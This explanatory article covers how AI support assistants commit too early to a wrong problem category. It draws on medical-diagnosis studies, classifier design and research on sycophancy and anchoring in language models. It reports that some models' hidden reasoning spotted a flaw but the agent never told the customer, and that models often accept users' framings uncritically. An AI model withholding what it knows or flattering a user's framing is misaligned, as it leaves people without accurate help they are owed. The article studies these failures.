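# How AI assistants can avoid fixing a user's problem in the wrong category too early

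## What it means to put a user's problem in a category

An AI assistant uses a language model to answer people's requests in conversation and, increasingly, to act on them by looking up orders, changing bookings or issuing refunds. To do any of this, it needs some view of what kind of problem the user has. A shop's assistant that reads a message as a refund request will ask for an order number and a reason for the return, but if it reads the same message as a fraud report, it will ask who placed the order. This first view is often right, and then it goes unnoticed. The assistant goes wrong when its view is mistaken or covers only part of the problem, and it keeps acting on that view after the user has supplied facts that don't fit.

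In an invented case, a customer writes to an online shop's assistant, "I need a refund for this order, I don't want it." The assistant asks for the order number and whether the item is unopened. Two turns later the customer says the parcel went to an unfamiliar address, then adds that the gift note mentions something only a former partner would know.

If the assistant treats the case as an ordinary refund, the task is simple. It checks the return window, records a reason, refunds the original card and closes the case. The unfamiliar address then looks like a delivery error, which if anything strengthens the claim to a refund, and the gift note is irrelevant.

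If a stranger has got into the account, the customer's "I don't want it" probably meant "I never ordered it". The assistant should ask whether the customer placed the order, look for other orders the customer doesn't recognize, secure the account, keep the order record and pass the case to whoever handles fraud at the shop. A refund alone returns the money for one parcel but leaves the stranger with access to the account, and perhaps to a stored card.

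Harassment by someone the customer knows calls for yet another kind of care, and some standard fraud steps can make it worse. A former partner may know the answers to the security questions or still read the inbox where the shop sends password resets. If the former partner paid for the order, they receive the refund and a notice revealing that the customer has seen the note. The assistant would first ask who else can get into the account and whether there is a safe way to reach the customer. It would save the note, avoid contacting anyone else and offer to bring in a human colleague. If it instead keeps treating the problem as a refund, it responds to a frightening disclosure with a question about packaging, and it may close the case without saving the note, which is the main piece of evidence.

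The two later messages change the odds of each kind of case, by an amount that depends on how common each kind is among the shop's customers. Neither message is proof, because people mistype addresses and couples who separate forget that they still share a shopping account. But together they make it worth asking whether the customer placed the order themselves, a question that isn't in any refund script.

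### Framing, premature commitment and reopening

An assistant's framing is its working view of what kind of problem the user has. The assistant may never state this view. In the example, the framing shows when the assistant asks whether the item is unopened, a question that makes sense only for a return.

Premature commitment means acting on one framing while the facts still allow others that would call for a different response. After the first message, the assistant can hold the refund framing without committing prematurely. It can also ask for the order number, which the shop needs whatever has happened. Issuing the refund right after the message about the address would be premature. A refund is a write action, a step that changes records outside the conversation, and a later apology in the chat does not reverse it. Read literally, the definition would cover nearly every refund, because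 any order could be fraudulent. It should therefore count only alternatives that are likely enough, or harmful enough, to justify taking the customer's time to check them.

Reopening a settled framing means treating it as uncertain again because of new or overlooked facts, without necessarily giving it up. Suppose the assistant asks who placed the order and the customer replies, "I did, and I've just realized that's my sister's new address." The assistant can go straight back to the refund. This was a false alarm, meaning that the reopened framing was right, and the customer only had to answer one question. The false alarm would have been much worse for the customer if the assistant had opened with a question about abusive former partners.

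A fact that doesn't fit can mean several things, each calling for a different repair. The framing may have been wrong from the start. If the customer never placed the order, the assistant should drop the return procedure, including the question about packaging. Or the framing may have been right but incomplete. Suppose the customer ordered the item as a present and changed their mind, and someone else then got into the account and altered the address and the note. The customer is still due a refund, which an assistant that deals only with the fraud will forget. The user's aim may also have changed. Perhaps the customer wanted the money at first but, after a second look at the note, cares more about keeping a record of it and would rather the shop left the order alone for now. The assistant should then follow the new request, without apologizing for a misreading it didn't make.

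The same two messages from the customer fit all of these. Asking "Did you place this order yourself?" distinguishes a wrong framing from an incomplete one, and asking "What would you like to happen now?" reveals a change of aim. Both are clarifying questions in a strict sense, because the assistant asks them to decide between different actions. It was reasonable to ask at the beginning whether the box was still sealed, but after the gift note, the answer would not change what the assistant should do first.

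### How a conversation reaches the model

A human agent remembers the start of a call. A language model normally gets the start of the conversation again, as text, every time the user writes. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means that the developer's software sends the full history with each request. (An option still in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, so that the software sends only the new messages.)

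The history includes the assistant's own replies, which Anthropic tells developers to add back unchanged. So by the time the customer mentions the unfamiliar address, the history already shows the assistant asking about packaging and perhaps promising a refund. Such replies usually record what the assistant decided but seldom how sure it was, although some models can also receive their earlier reasoning if the developer sends it back. Anthropic also lets developers insert assistant messages they wrote themselves, so a canned "I can help with your return" can appear under the same label as the model's own replies. However, the history also keeps the customer's first message word for word, and the model can still interpret it differently the fifth time it reads it.

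The company that deploys the assistant, known as the operator, adds its own instructions. These usually apply from the first turn, but on several Claude models an operator can add one partway through, with the same authority. The operator also chooses the assistant's tools, which are functions it can call in other systems. If the shop has provided only an order lookup and a refund function, the assistant may recognize the harassment but be unable to lock the account. It can then tell the customer so and, if possible, pass the case to a person.

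Long conversations add a complication, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the quality of responses also declines as a conversation grows. The company's remedy, compaction, replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes. OpenAI offers a similar feature, which starts once the conversation passes a set length. With Anthropic's version, developers can keep the latest turns word for word and write their own instructions for the summary, in case the default one drops something that a later turn needs. If the model has framed the problem wrongly, the summary can drop the detail that would correct it. "Customer wants refund for unwanted order; parcel went to wrong address" is a fair summary of a refund case, but it omits the gift note. Once the summary replaces the original turns, the model can't recover the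 note by rereading the conversation.

### Why categorize early at all

An assistant that waits for the facts before forming any view of the problem doesn't know which facts to ask for. A provisional category narrows a hundred possible questions to two or three relevant ones, and the shop can use it to decide whose queue the case belongs in. It also saves time, because most people who ask for a refund want a refund and would rather not answer a lot of questions first.

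There is some evidence from medicine that early commitment is useful in itself. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) describes a computer model based on an earlier study by Rudolph of 39 anesthesia residents in a simulated operating room. The patient, a mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman with appendicitis, was not getting enough air because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Every other plausible diagnosis had some evidence against it.

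The residents went about this in four ways. Some stalled because they could not settle on a diagnosis, so they did nothing that would have produced new information. Others fixated on a diagnosis they had chosen quickly, repeating the same treatment and taking the results as support for the diagnosis. A third group jumped from one diagnosis to the next without testing or treating any of them thoroughly, which Rudolph, in *Into the big muddy and out again*, called "diagnostic vagabonding". Some of this group thought of the blocked tube and then discarded the idea. The adaptive residents worked through the treatment steps for a diagnosis and moved on when the steps failed.

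In the computer model, some reluctance to abandon the leading diagnosis helped because it kept the simulated doctor pursuing it long enough to gather informative results. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people too successfully to avoid fixation could push them into vagabonding. They also acknowledge that their source was one study of one scenario, so the model is better evidence of how commitment can help than of how often it does.

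The parallel with a shop's assistant holds well for questions and lookups. An assistant that asks one question about fraud, one about delivery and one about the former partner, but never opens the order record, is vagabonding. The parallel is weaker for refunds. A resident who tries a treatment learns something from how the patient responds. An assistant that issues a refund learns almost nothing about who placed the order, because the customer is glad to have the money back whoever placed it.

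### The data/frame theory

Psychologists who study how experienced people make sense of unclear situations already have words for most of this. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) describes the research project for the US Army, which ran from 2001 to 2004, that produced the data/frame theory. *Data-Frame Theory*, a page on Gary Klein's website, dates the theory's introduction to 2006.

The theory concerns sensemaking, the deliberate effort to understand events, usually after a surprise. A frame is a structure, such as a story, map or script, that explains facts by relating them to one another. Sieck and colleagues define sensemaking as "fitting data into a frame, and fitting a frame around the data", and people do both at once. They start from some perspective, "however minimal" (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006, *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*). That perspective determines what they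 count as data, and the data in turn force them to change it. An assistant's framing works in much the same way, so an assistant that is processing a return doesn't treat a gift note as evidence.

People build frames from a few early facts, known in the theory as anchors. (Anchoring, the influence of the first information people receive on their later judgments, is a related idea with its own experimental literature.) Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, a plain-language account of the theory for business readers, adds that people find it hard to reuse a fact in a new frame once it has anchored an old one. For example, someone who has taken "I don't want it" as a change of mind has to make an effort to hear it as "I never ordered it".

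Once people have a frame, they can elaborate it by filling in its gaps, as the assistant does when it asks about the packaging. They can question it when something violates an expectation, for instance when a customer doesn't recognize the address on their own order. They can preserve it by explaining the anomaly away, for example by deciding that the courier made a mistake. This isn't necessarily wrong, since couriers do make mistakes. Or they can replace it by picking new anchors, recovering facts they had discarded and revising their goals. Here, the gift note would become central, and protecting the account would come before returning the money. Sieck and colleagues also list comparing rival frames and seeking a frame when none is at hand.

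Hutton (2019) notes in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise* that researchers have done little to validate the theory since the original work, and that its founders meant it for surprises rather than for situations that unfold as expected. The theory also describes people, so applying it to a language model gives names to the model's behavior but implies nothing about its internal workings. One of its findings may not apply to language models. Hutton reports that experts and novices reason about situations in the same way, and that experts do better because they have more frames to draw on. A language model has presumably met many descriptions of both fraud and stalking in its training text, so a shortage of frames is unlikely to be its main difficulty.

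An experiment from the army project comes closer to the assistant's problem. Sieck and colleagues gave participants a real case from Kosovo, where US forces had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. As the forces cut the escort from two armored vehicles to none, ridership fell from 60–80 students a day to 10. The students' mothers were keeping them at home, but the officers on the spot had assumed that the students were deciding for themselves. Half of the experts questioned whether the decision was the students' own, compared with 23% of other participants with field experience, 9% of trained novices and 5% of laypeople. These figures are rough because there were only about sixty people in four groups, but the difference between people with and without field experience was statistically significant. Only three participants suggested that the family was deciding, and field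 experience made no difference to that.

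## Where the first category comes from

In the running example, the customer supplies the category by writing "refund" in the first sentence. In many shops, a menu would supply it first, because the customer would have to press a button marked "Returns and refunds" before typing anything. When a message names no problem, such as "Order 4471, please help", the model has to guess. The customer may ask for the wrong remedy, the menu may lack the right button, and the model's guess will tend to miss rare problems.

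### The user's own label

People who contact a company tend to name the remedy they want or the nearest category they know. Someone who receives an unexpected parcel knows that shops give refunds but may not know that this shop has a fraud team. An assistant should take the customer's term seriously because it is usually right, but language models question such terms less often than people do.

The best-known evidence comes from work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users too much. One form of it is accepting a question's assumptions without probing them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a longboarder who asked, after a few bad falls and a near collision with a car, how to become more fearless. OpenAI's GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. A human respondent answered that the fear was normal and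 worth listening to.

In the final version of *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered in earlier studies. GPT-4o judged whether each answer challenged the user's framing, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. The models left the framing unchallenged in 88% of answers, compared with 60% for people. The researchers also collected 3,777 statements from a Reddit advice forum that rest on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models did not challenge the assumption in 86% of cases, but there were no human answers for comparison.

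The 60% figure for humans matters as much as the 88%, because it shows that accepting a framing is normal and often right. The test is also easy to pass. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reproduces an adapted version of the judge's instructions, in which pushback in any part of the reply counts as a challenge.

How readily a model accepts a user's framing also depends on whether the user reaches it through an app or an API, the interface that developers build on. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the consumer apps of four newer models with their APIs. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and in every case the forum had decided that the poster was. ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing 29.9 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, while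 Gemini accepted it 4.5 points less often in the app. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps was responsible. They also submitted each post to each app three times in fresh conversations. All three replies got the same verdict on framing only 73.5% of the time, and in the remaining cases some replies accepted the poster's framing while others did not.

The XY problem, as programmers call it, is closer to what happens at a refund desk than relationship advice is. A person asks for help with an attempted solution (X) and leaves out the actual problem (Y). *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 such requests. Most are synthetic. In one, a baker whose frosting keeps sliding off the cupcakes asks what will thicken it, when the problem is that the cupcakes are too warm. Another 1,741 come from question-and-answer sites, chiefly for programmers, and the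 team gathered 102 everyday ones by hand.

On the everyday set, the five models made the underlying problem the main subject of their reply 29–36% of the time, compared with 82% for the human answers. The true gap is probably smaller, because Yerukola and colleagues used those same human answers to work out what each person really needed. The models could also identify the better answer more often than they wrote it, and this result doesn't depend on the human comparison. When they had to choose between two ready-made replies to the everyday requests, they picked the one that addressed the underlying problem 64–79% of the time.

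A similar gap appears in customer service. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adapted an existing test in which a simulated user plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. It added a mistaken remedy to the customer's request, such as an upgrade to business class that the customer believed would solve everything. The study kept the original request in place and instructed the simulated customer to give way if the agent objected. Even so, the scores of five models fell by 11% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 37% (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

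Wu and colleagues also examined the hidden reasoning of three Gemini models. On average, this reasoning identified the flaw, or the policy that ruled out the remedy, in 92% of conversations. In 23–34% of those conversations, depending on the model, the agent never told the customer. So a shop's assistant may well identify the gift note as odd and still continue with the return. A general warning about such requests in the agent's instructions reduced the loss unevenly, from 26.5% to 7.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but only from 37.2% to 20.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

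### Menus and keywords

The product often sets the category before a language model reads anything. If a shop's menu offers "Track my order", "Return an item" and "Payment problem", a customer whose former partner is sending them parcels will pick whichever seems least wrong.

Twitter's form for reporting tweets had this problem. As Twitter described it in December 2021, people had to tick one violation from a list, even if the tweet seemed both suspicious and abusive. They were often choosing just after something had upset them, and without knowing the rules in detail. Twitter began testing a "symptoms-first" process with a small group in the United States, comparing it to a doctor asking where it hurts rather than whether the leg is broken. In the new process, Twitter first asked people what had happened, then named the rule that seemed to apply and let them confirm or reject it.

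About six months later the company extended the process to everyone and, Engadget reported, credited it with a 50% increase in "actionable reports". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the figure is the company's own and the coverage doesn't explain what made a report actionable. The redesign also made it easier to report abuse aimed at somebody else and added options for hate speech, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the opening question. The Independent's *Twitter revamps the way users call out harassment, spam, and misinformation* makes clear that the figure dates from before Elon Musk bought the company, so it doesn't show how well the process worked under him.

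Other products let people type freely but react only to certain words. In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reported that all of the ten largest US commercial banks used chatbots and that much of the industry relied on simple ones that follow a decision tree or match keywords. With these, a customer may have to use specific words before the bank recognizes that they are disputing a charge. This matters because banks have legal duties when a customer raises a dispute. Some chatbots answered a dispute by repeating the record that the customer was disputing.

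One complaint to the CFPB shows how a category can exclude a person entirely. The writer had received a debt collection notice from a company they said they owed nothing, and the company's chat kept sending them to a login page. "I don't have an account, how can I login?" they wrote. The chat's designers had assumed that every user would have an account, so rewording the request could not help.

Because the CFPB worked largely from complaints, it could show how these failures happen but not how often. Its report also predates the spread of language models in customer service, and these models cope far better with unexpected wording. In May 2025, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, listed in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The list includes a data security circular cited in the chatbot report, but not the report itself, which never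 imposed obligations and was still online in July 2026. In the same notice, the CFPB announced that it was cutting its enforcement back to what the law strictly requires. The findings therefore stand as a description of 2023, but the report's warning that the agency would hold banks to account carries less weight than it did.

### How a classifier picks one label

Between the menu and the open conversation there is often an intent classifier, a program that sorts messages into a fixed list of types, or intents. Somebody at the shop first writes the list. People then go through a few thousand old messages and give each one a label, and the program learns from these examples. When a new message arrives, the program converts the text into numbers and computes a score for every intent. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with a formula called softmax:

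p(intent) = e^(score of that intent) / sum of e^(score) over all intents

The system chooses the intent with the highest probability. If that probability is below a threshold the shop has set, the system asks the customer to rephrase or brings in a person.

Suppose the customer had written, "I never ordered this and I want my money back." That is both a fraud report and a refund request. Say the classifier gives refund a score of 2, fraud 1.7 and late delivery –1. Softmax turns these invented scores into probabilities of 56%, 41% and 3%. Refund has the highest probability and clears a 50% threshold, so the system forwards the message as a refund request, usually without passing on the 41% for fraud.

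The formula can raise the probability of one label only by lowering the others. Any evidence of fraud therefore makes a refund request look less likely, even though this customer's message plainly involves both. A figure of 56% looks like doubt about which label is right, although the message isn't ambiguous. The training examples have the same defect, because whoever labeled a mixed message had to choose a single label for it.

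The usual fix is a multi-label classifier, which turns each score into a separate probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(–score)). The same three scores then become 88%, 85% and 27%, so both real problems get a high probability. The shop still has to decide which to handle first and has to relabel its old messages, which is probably why many shops keep the simpler classifier.

Neither kind can return an intent that isn't on the list. If the list doesn't include "harassment", a message about being harassed by a former partner will get a different label or, with luck, fall below the threshold. A language model told to choose from a list has the same limit, although a developer can let it return two labels or answer "none of these".

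A better classifier would not have helped the customer in the running example, because the first message contains no sign of fraud. If the system classifies only that message, the later facts that suggest fraud go to the refund agent and the classifier never processes them.

### What happens after the label

Once a message has a label, the system can send it to a specialized agent with its own instructions and tools. A typical refund tool requires an order number and a reason from a short list, such as "damaged", "late" or "changed mind". The agent has to fit the case to one of those reasons to use the tool, and it may have no tools for anything but refunds.

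*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail one such system, which handles customer service for the food-delivery company Keeta. The agent loads a "Skill", a written procedure for one type of case. Under the refund Skill, it first calls a tool that identifies the order in question. If the tool finds none, the agent may reply only by asking the customer to pick the order from a list. If the customer says that the order on screen is the wrong one, the agent must ask for the right one and must not reuse what it found out about the first.

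In one conversation from Saudi Arabia in August 2026, a customer wrote that the company had taken their money but not confirmed their order. The agent loaded the refund Skill and asked them to select the order. A card then suggested one from a merchant that Jiang and colleagues call Merchant B. The customer replied that they had ordered from Merchant A, but the agent looked up the Merchant B order and reported that it had arrived. The customer explained that the new order was for desserts from Merchant A. The agent acknowledged the difference in its reply, but the card below still showed the Merchant B order, now marked as confirmed.

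The customer clicked "confirm" and wrote "Yes". The agent then told them to contact a specialist because they had confirmed a completed order. The conversation passed to a human after five and a half minutes, during which nobody had checked the dessert order.

The company's inspectors classed this as a failure and traced it to the agent's first lookup of the wrong order. The model wasn't the only cause, because the tool kept returning the Merchant B order after the customer's correction. The mistake was also about which order the customer meant, not what kind of problem they had. But a problem type stored the same way could remain after a correction just as easily, since the agent can agree with the customer in the chat while the record stays unchanged.

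Handoffs also tend to pass on the record. Depending on the design, the next agent or human colleague may receive the whole conversation or only a label, an order number and a short summary. In the dessert case, the system had recorded a customer's confirmation of the wrong order, so a colleague who started from that entry would have repeated the agent's mistake.

### Guessing the commonest case

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to choose the right response. When one arrives without a menu choice or a useful label, the model fills the gap with whatever is most likely, which is often sensible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people send the first message in the running example, and 980 have changed their minds, 15 have a stranger in their account and 5 are hearing from someone they fear. An assistant that always assumes a change of mind will be right 98% of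 the time. The other 20 customers have the most to lose, but misjudging all of them lowers the shop's overall accuracy by only two percentage points.

The model's estimate of which problems are likely comes partly from its training text, which may not match this shop's customers. A shop that sells mostly gifts will handle more parcels that the recipient never ordered than a shop that sells printer ink. The operator can correct for this by describing its usual cases in the instructions, but that also makes the model more likely to mistake an unusual case for a usual one.

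A guess is harder to correct than a menu choice because the customer may not know that the assistant has guessed. The assistant could ask a clarifying question instead, or state its assumption: "I'll treat this as a return, but tell me if you didn't place the order."

Keeta's system shows the customer its guess. In both conversations that Jiang and colleagues describe, it proposed a problem before the customer had written anything. In the second, it proposed "When will I get my money back?" The customer answered no and named an order from Merchant A. A few messages later, they explained that they had canceled the order because the driver was late and still had no refund after more than an hour. The guess was about right, but the customer had rejected it, perhaps because they read it as a general question about refund times when they wanted to talk about one late driver.

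The inspectors found no fault with the agent in this case, because the tool had returned no order and the agent had asked the customer to pick one, as the Skill required. That verdict is fair to the agent, but the Skill may still have served this customer poorly, since they had already named the merchant and the last thing on the screen was a card for a different merchant. Jiang and colleagues separate the model's errors from faults in the Skills, but only in conversations that the inspectors have already confirmed as failures. These two conversations were picked to illustrate the inspection process, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

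### Why companies keep fixed categories

Companies have good reasons to keep fixed categories rather than let the model respond to whatever the customer describes. With fixed categories, two customers in the same position are more likely to get the same treatment. A shop that records fraud as fraud can notice when it doubles, and a regulator can check how long each case took. Legal rights depend on categories too, so a bank customer is better off with a problem logged as a recognized dispute than with a sympathetic conversation that nobody logs as one.

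Written procedures also make it possible to identify an agent's mistakes. The inspectors at Keeta could fault the agent over the dessert order because the Skill forbids reusing the result for an order the customer has rejected. Without that rule, they would have known only that the customer was frustrated and the agent sounded polite throughout.

But none of this requires the customer to choose the category, or the system to choose it from the first sentence. Twitter still enforced only its existing rules, but it had people describe what had happened before anyone attached a rule to it. The company hoped to learn about problems it had no rule for yet, which a list of boxes can't reveal. A shop could similarly open with "What happened with this order?" and keep the customer's words alongside whatever label it assigns. Then, even if the shop has no category for harassment, the gift note stays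 in the record for a colleague to find.

Most people who want a refund will find the question slower than a button, and some will answer "I don't want it", from which the shop learns nothing new. Asking the customer to confirm the category afterwards is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. One of the two Keeta customers rejected a guess that was roughly right, and the other confirmed an order they had just said was not theirs. That second customer had already described the right order plainly, and the system should have given the description more weight than the click.

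## How a first label biases judgment in people and in language models

A colleague who takes over a case labeled "refund" can still read the conversation and disagree with the label. Doctors can likewise question a patient's existing diagnosis, but experiments show that a wrong one misleads many of them even when a few questions would reveal the error. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, but mostly with numbers rather than categories.

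### Anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which people's estimates are "biased toward the initially presented values" (quoted in Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*). Tversky and Kahneman showed people an arbitrary number and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who had seen 65 gave higher estimates than people who had seen 10 (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025, *Anchors in the Machine*).

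Doctors use the word "anchoring" more loosely. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017) defines it as fixating early on one feature of a case at the expense of the whole. The paper defines confirmation bias as seeking or accepting only information that supports the suspected diagnosis, and premature closure as accepting a diagnosis without considering reasonable alternatives.

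An assistant might show any of these in the refund case. It would be anchoring if it gave the word "refund" too much weight when interpreting the unfamiliar address. It would show confirmation bias if it asked only questions that could support a return, such as whether the courier has misdelivered before. It would show premature closure if it issued the refund without asking anything else. The remedies differ because an assistant that closes too early needs to ask more questions, while one with confirmation bias may already be asking plenty, but only about returns.

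Prakash and colleagues reviewed 70 simulated emergencies handled by 25 first-year doctors at an Australian hospital. Two assessors found premature closure in 79% of the sessions and anchoring in 76%, and the two tended to occur together. The doctors still reached the correct diagnosis in 85% of sessions, so most of those who closed prematurely were right anyway. The most common error, in 90% of sessions, was to stop searching after the first diagnosis, without looking for a second problem or an underlying cause. A shop's AI assistant makes the same error when it correctly identifies a return but misses that a stranger has access to the customer's account. The assessors knew the answer to every scenario, so hindsight may have raised the error rates.

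### A wrong diagnosis from the family doctor

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, tested the effect of a label by varying only the label. They asked 156 fourth-year medical students in Basel to assess a patient in a simulated emergency department. A mannequin, voiced by an experienced doctor, represented a 49-year-old man having a heart attack. The patient told every student that he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and shortness of breath and had been sent in urgently.

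The students were randomly divided into three equal groups. One group heard that the family doctor considered the case an emergency, another that the doctor considered it a heart attack, and the third that the doctor considered it a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After that, the patient spoke only when asked and answered from the same script.

Of the students who heard no diagnosis, 92% recognized the heart attack (48 of 52), as did 94% of those who heard the correct one. Of those who heard the wrong one, only 27% recognized it (14 of 52), and 60% repeated the family doctor's mistake. They did worse even though the researchers gave them five minutes instead of four, to allow for checking the diagnosis, and accepted an answer as correct if it merely listed a heart attack as a possibility.

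The team then repeated the experiment with 44 physicians, typically eight to ten years out of medical school. Of those who heard no diagnosis, 95% (20 of 21) recognized the heart attack, compared with 65% (15 of 23) of those who heard the wrong one. Six of the 23 (26%) repeated the wrong diagnosis, although the abstract gives 19%. Meyer and colleagues had planned for about 80 physicians but stopped early because the difference had already passed a limit they had set in advance. Trials that stop for this reason tend to overstate the effect, so the gap between physicians and students is less certain than it appears from the percentages.

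People acted on the diagnosis they believed. Nearly half of the students who were told no diagnosis gave nitroglycerin, a heart drug, compared with 4 of the 52 who had heard "pulmonary embolism". Twenty-two of those 52 ordered a blood test for clots, which none of the students who were told no diagnosis did. The physicians behaved similarly, except that most of them still ordered an electrocardiogram, the test most likely to reveal the mistake. In the misinformed groups, 91% of physicians either named the heart attack or ordered this test, compared with 54% of students. So a routine test would probably have protected most of the patients whose physician was wrong. A shop can similarly have its system check for a new delivery address before any refund, which takes none of the customer's time.

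Students who recovered from the wrong label were more likely than those who didn't to have asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread. The patient would have told them that it was "pressing and constricting" and reached his left elbow and neck, which are typical signs of a heart attack. The students who recovered didn't ask more questions (the median was seven in both groups), have more medical knowledge, or do more to check for an embolism. Among the physicians, only the question about spreading was linked to recovery.

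Students who had listed these signs in an earlier questionnaire were no more likely to ask about them, so many knew the signs but didn't use that knowledge. The questions may not have caused the recovery, because a student who already suspected a heart attack would be more likely to ask them. But they are the right kind of question, since a heart attack and an embolism would usually produce different answers. Similarly, asking once who placed the order would help the shop's customer more than asking four more questions about the condition of the box.

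### A distracting fact early or late

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studied true facts that suggest the wrong disease, whereas the label in Basel was false. One of its written cases describes a man with liver cirrhosis who had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, which can lead a reader to conclude that the cancer is back. The researchers gave 12 cases to 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each student read some cases without the distracting fact, some with it at the beginning and some with it at the end.

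On a scale where 1 means fully correct, the students averaged 0.27 without the distraction, 0.11 when it came early and 0.17 when it came late. These are drops of 59% and 38%, close to the 61% and 36% given in the study's text. The difference between early and late was not statistically significant. Students gave the diagnosis suggested by the distraction in 33% of cases when it came early, 30% when it came late and 13% when it was absent.

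Position did affect reading speed. Students spent 0.49 seconds per word on cases without a distraction and 0.44 on those where it came first, a difference of about eight seconds on a 150-word case. When the distraction came last, their speed didn't change significantly. Al Essa and colleagues reason that students weighing two diagnoses would have slowed down, so they take the faster reading as a sign of premature closure. They acknowledge that it could also be confirmation bias, because someone only checking a favorite diagnosis might read quickly too. Their instructions may have contributed, since they asked students to work as fast as possible and told them that "the first impression is often correct".

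The two teams seem to disagree about whether knowledge protects people from this bias. Al Essa and colleagues attribute the bias to a lack of knowledge, citing their earlier work, in which it disappeared once physicians knew which findings distinguish similar diseases. In the Basel study, knowledge made no difference. But the Basel questionnaire covered heart rhythms and the typical signs of five emergencies, including heart attack but not embolism. A student can know that the pain of a heart attack spreads without knowing that this helps to rule out an embolism. The low scores in the 2026 experiment also show that its students struggled even without a distraction.

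### How researchers measure anchoring in language models

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, adapted the classic procedure. They first asked a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, for instance, and then how many it has. They repeated this 100 times with a high number and 100 times with a low one, and computed an anchoring index:

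index = |median answer after high anchor – median answer after low anchor| / (high anchor – low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 2,500 and 500, and the median answers are 1,600 and 1,000. The index is then 600 / 2,000, or 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The index doesn't show direction, so a model whose answers moved away from the anchors would also count as anchored.

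In a second test, Huang and colleagues put an irrelevant number before the question. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about the weight of a pelican. Across both tests, the 11 models were clearly anchored on 22% to 61% of the questions. The comparison questions usually influenced the larger models more than the irrelevant numbers did. GPT-4o, for example, was clearly anchored on 37% of the questions in the comparison test and 13% in the irrelevant-number test.

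Another method is to examine the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Valencia-Clavijo had six models assign a probability to every answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged each model's answers, weighting each by its probability. Comparing the averages after a high and a low anchor can reveal an influence too small to change the most likely answer. The averages mostly moved toward the anchor, but the models, which included GPT-2, were small and old.

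*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tested something closer to a choice between categories by having four small models choose from nine fixed answers. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The team measured the difference between each model's raw scores for the correct answer and the anchor, before softmax turns scores into probabilities, and checked how it changed when a sentence about a slot machine mentioned the anchor. In all four models, the mention raised the anchor's score relative to the correct answer's.

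### Whether larger and reasoning models resist better

Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models, and the least in two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. By contrast, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) reports that the stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the anchor or to reason step by step. In a pricing test, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o, 6% for GPT-4.5 and no effect in the other models.

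Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an anchor. Lou and Sun's hints included facts and expert opinions, and a capable model has some reason to follow an expert but none to follow a slot machine's output.

The choice of models to compare also matters. Huang and colleagues compared reasoning models with models that differed from them in many ways. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, instead paired each reasoning model with a close relative or with the same model with reasoning turned off. He tested seven models on 30 business scenarios covering six biases. Only anchoring reliably ran in the same direction as in people. It shifted the models' answers by an average of 16% of the answer scale. Across all six biases, the reasoning models did no better than the models they were paired with.

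This doesn't rule out that reasoning models are slightly less prone to anchoring. Only five of the scenarios tested anchoring, and the least anchored model was a reasoning model, while the most anchored was not.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests the newest models in this research. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed their answers little when Jhang presented a number as the output of a random-number generator. However, a preliminary check had shown that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew too many of the answers for a fair test, and a model that knows the answer doesn't need to rely on the anchor. Owusu and colleagues mention a related finding from earlier work, that models resist anchors when they are confident, even if their own answer is wrong, and follow them when they are unsure, even if their own answer is right. A support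 assistant is more vulnerable to anchors than a model answering trivia, because it can't have learned from training who placed this customer's order.

### What reduces anchoring

Huang and colleagues tried six remedies on two small models. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model was clearly anchored.

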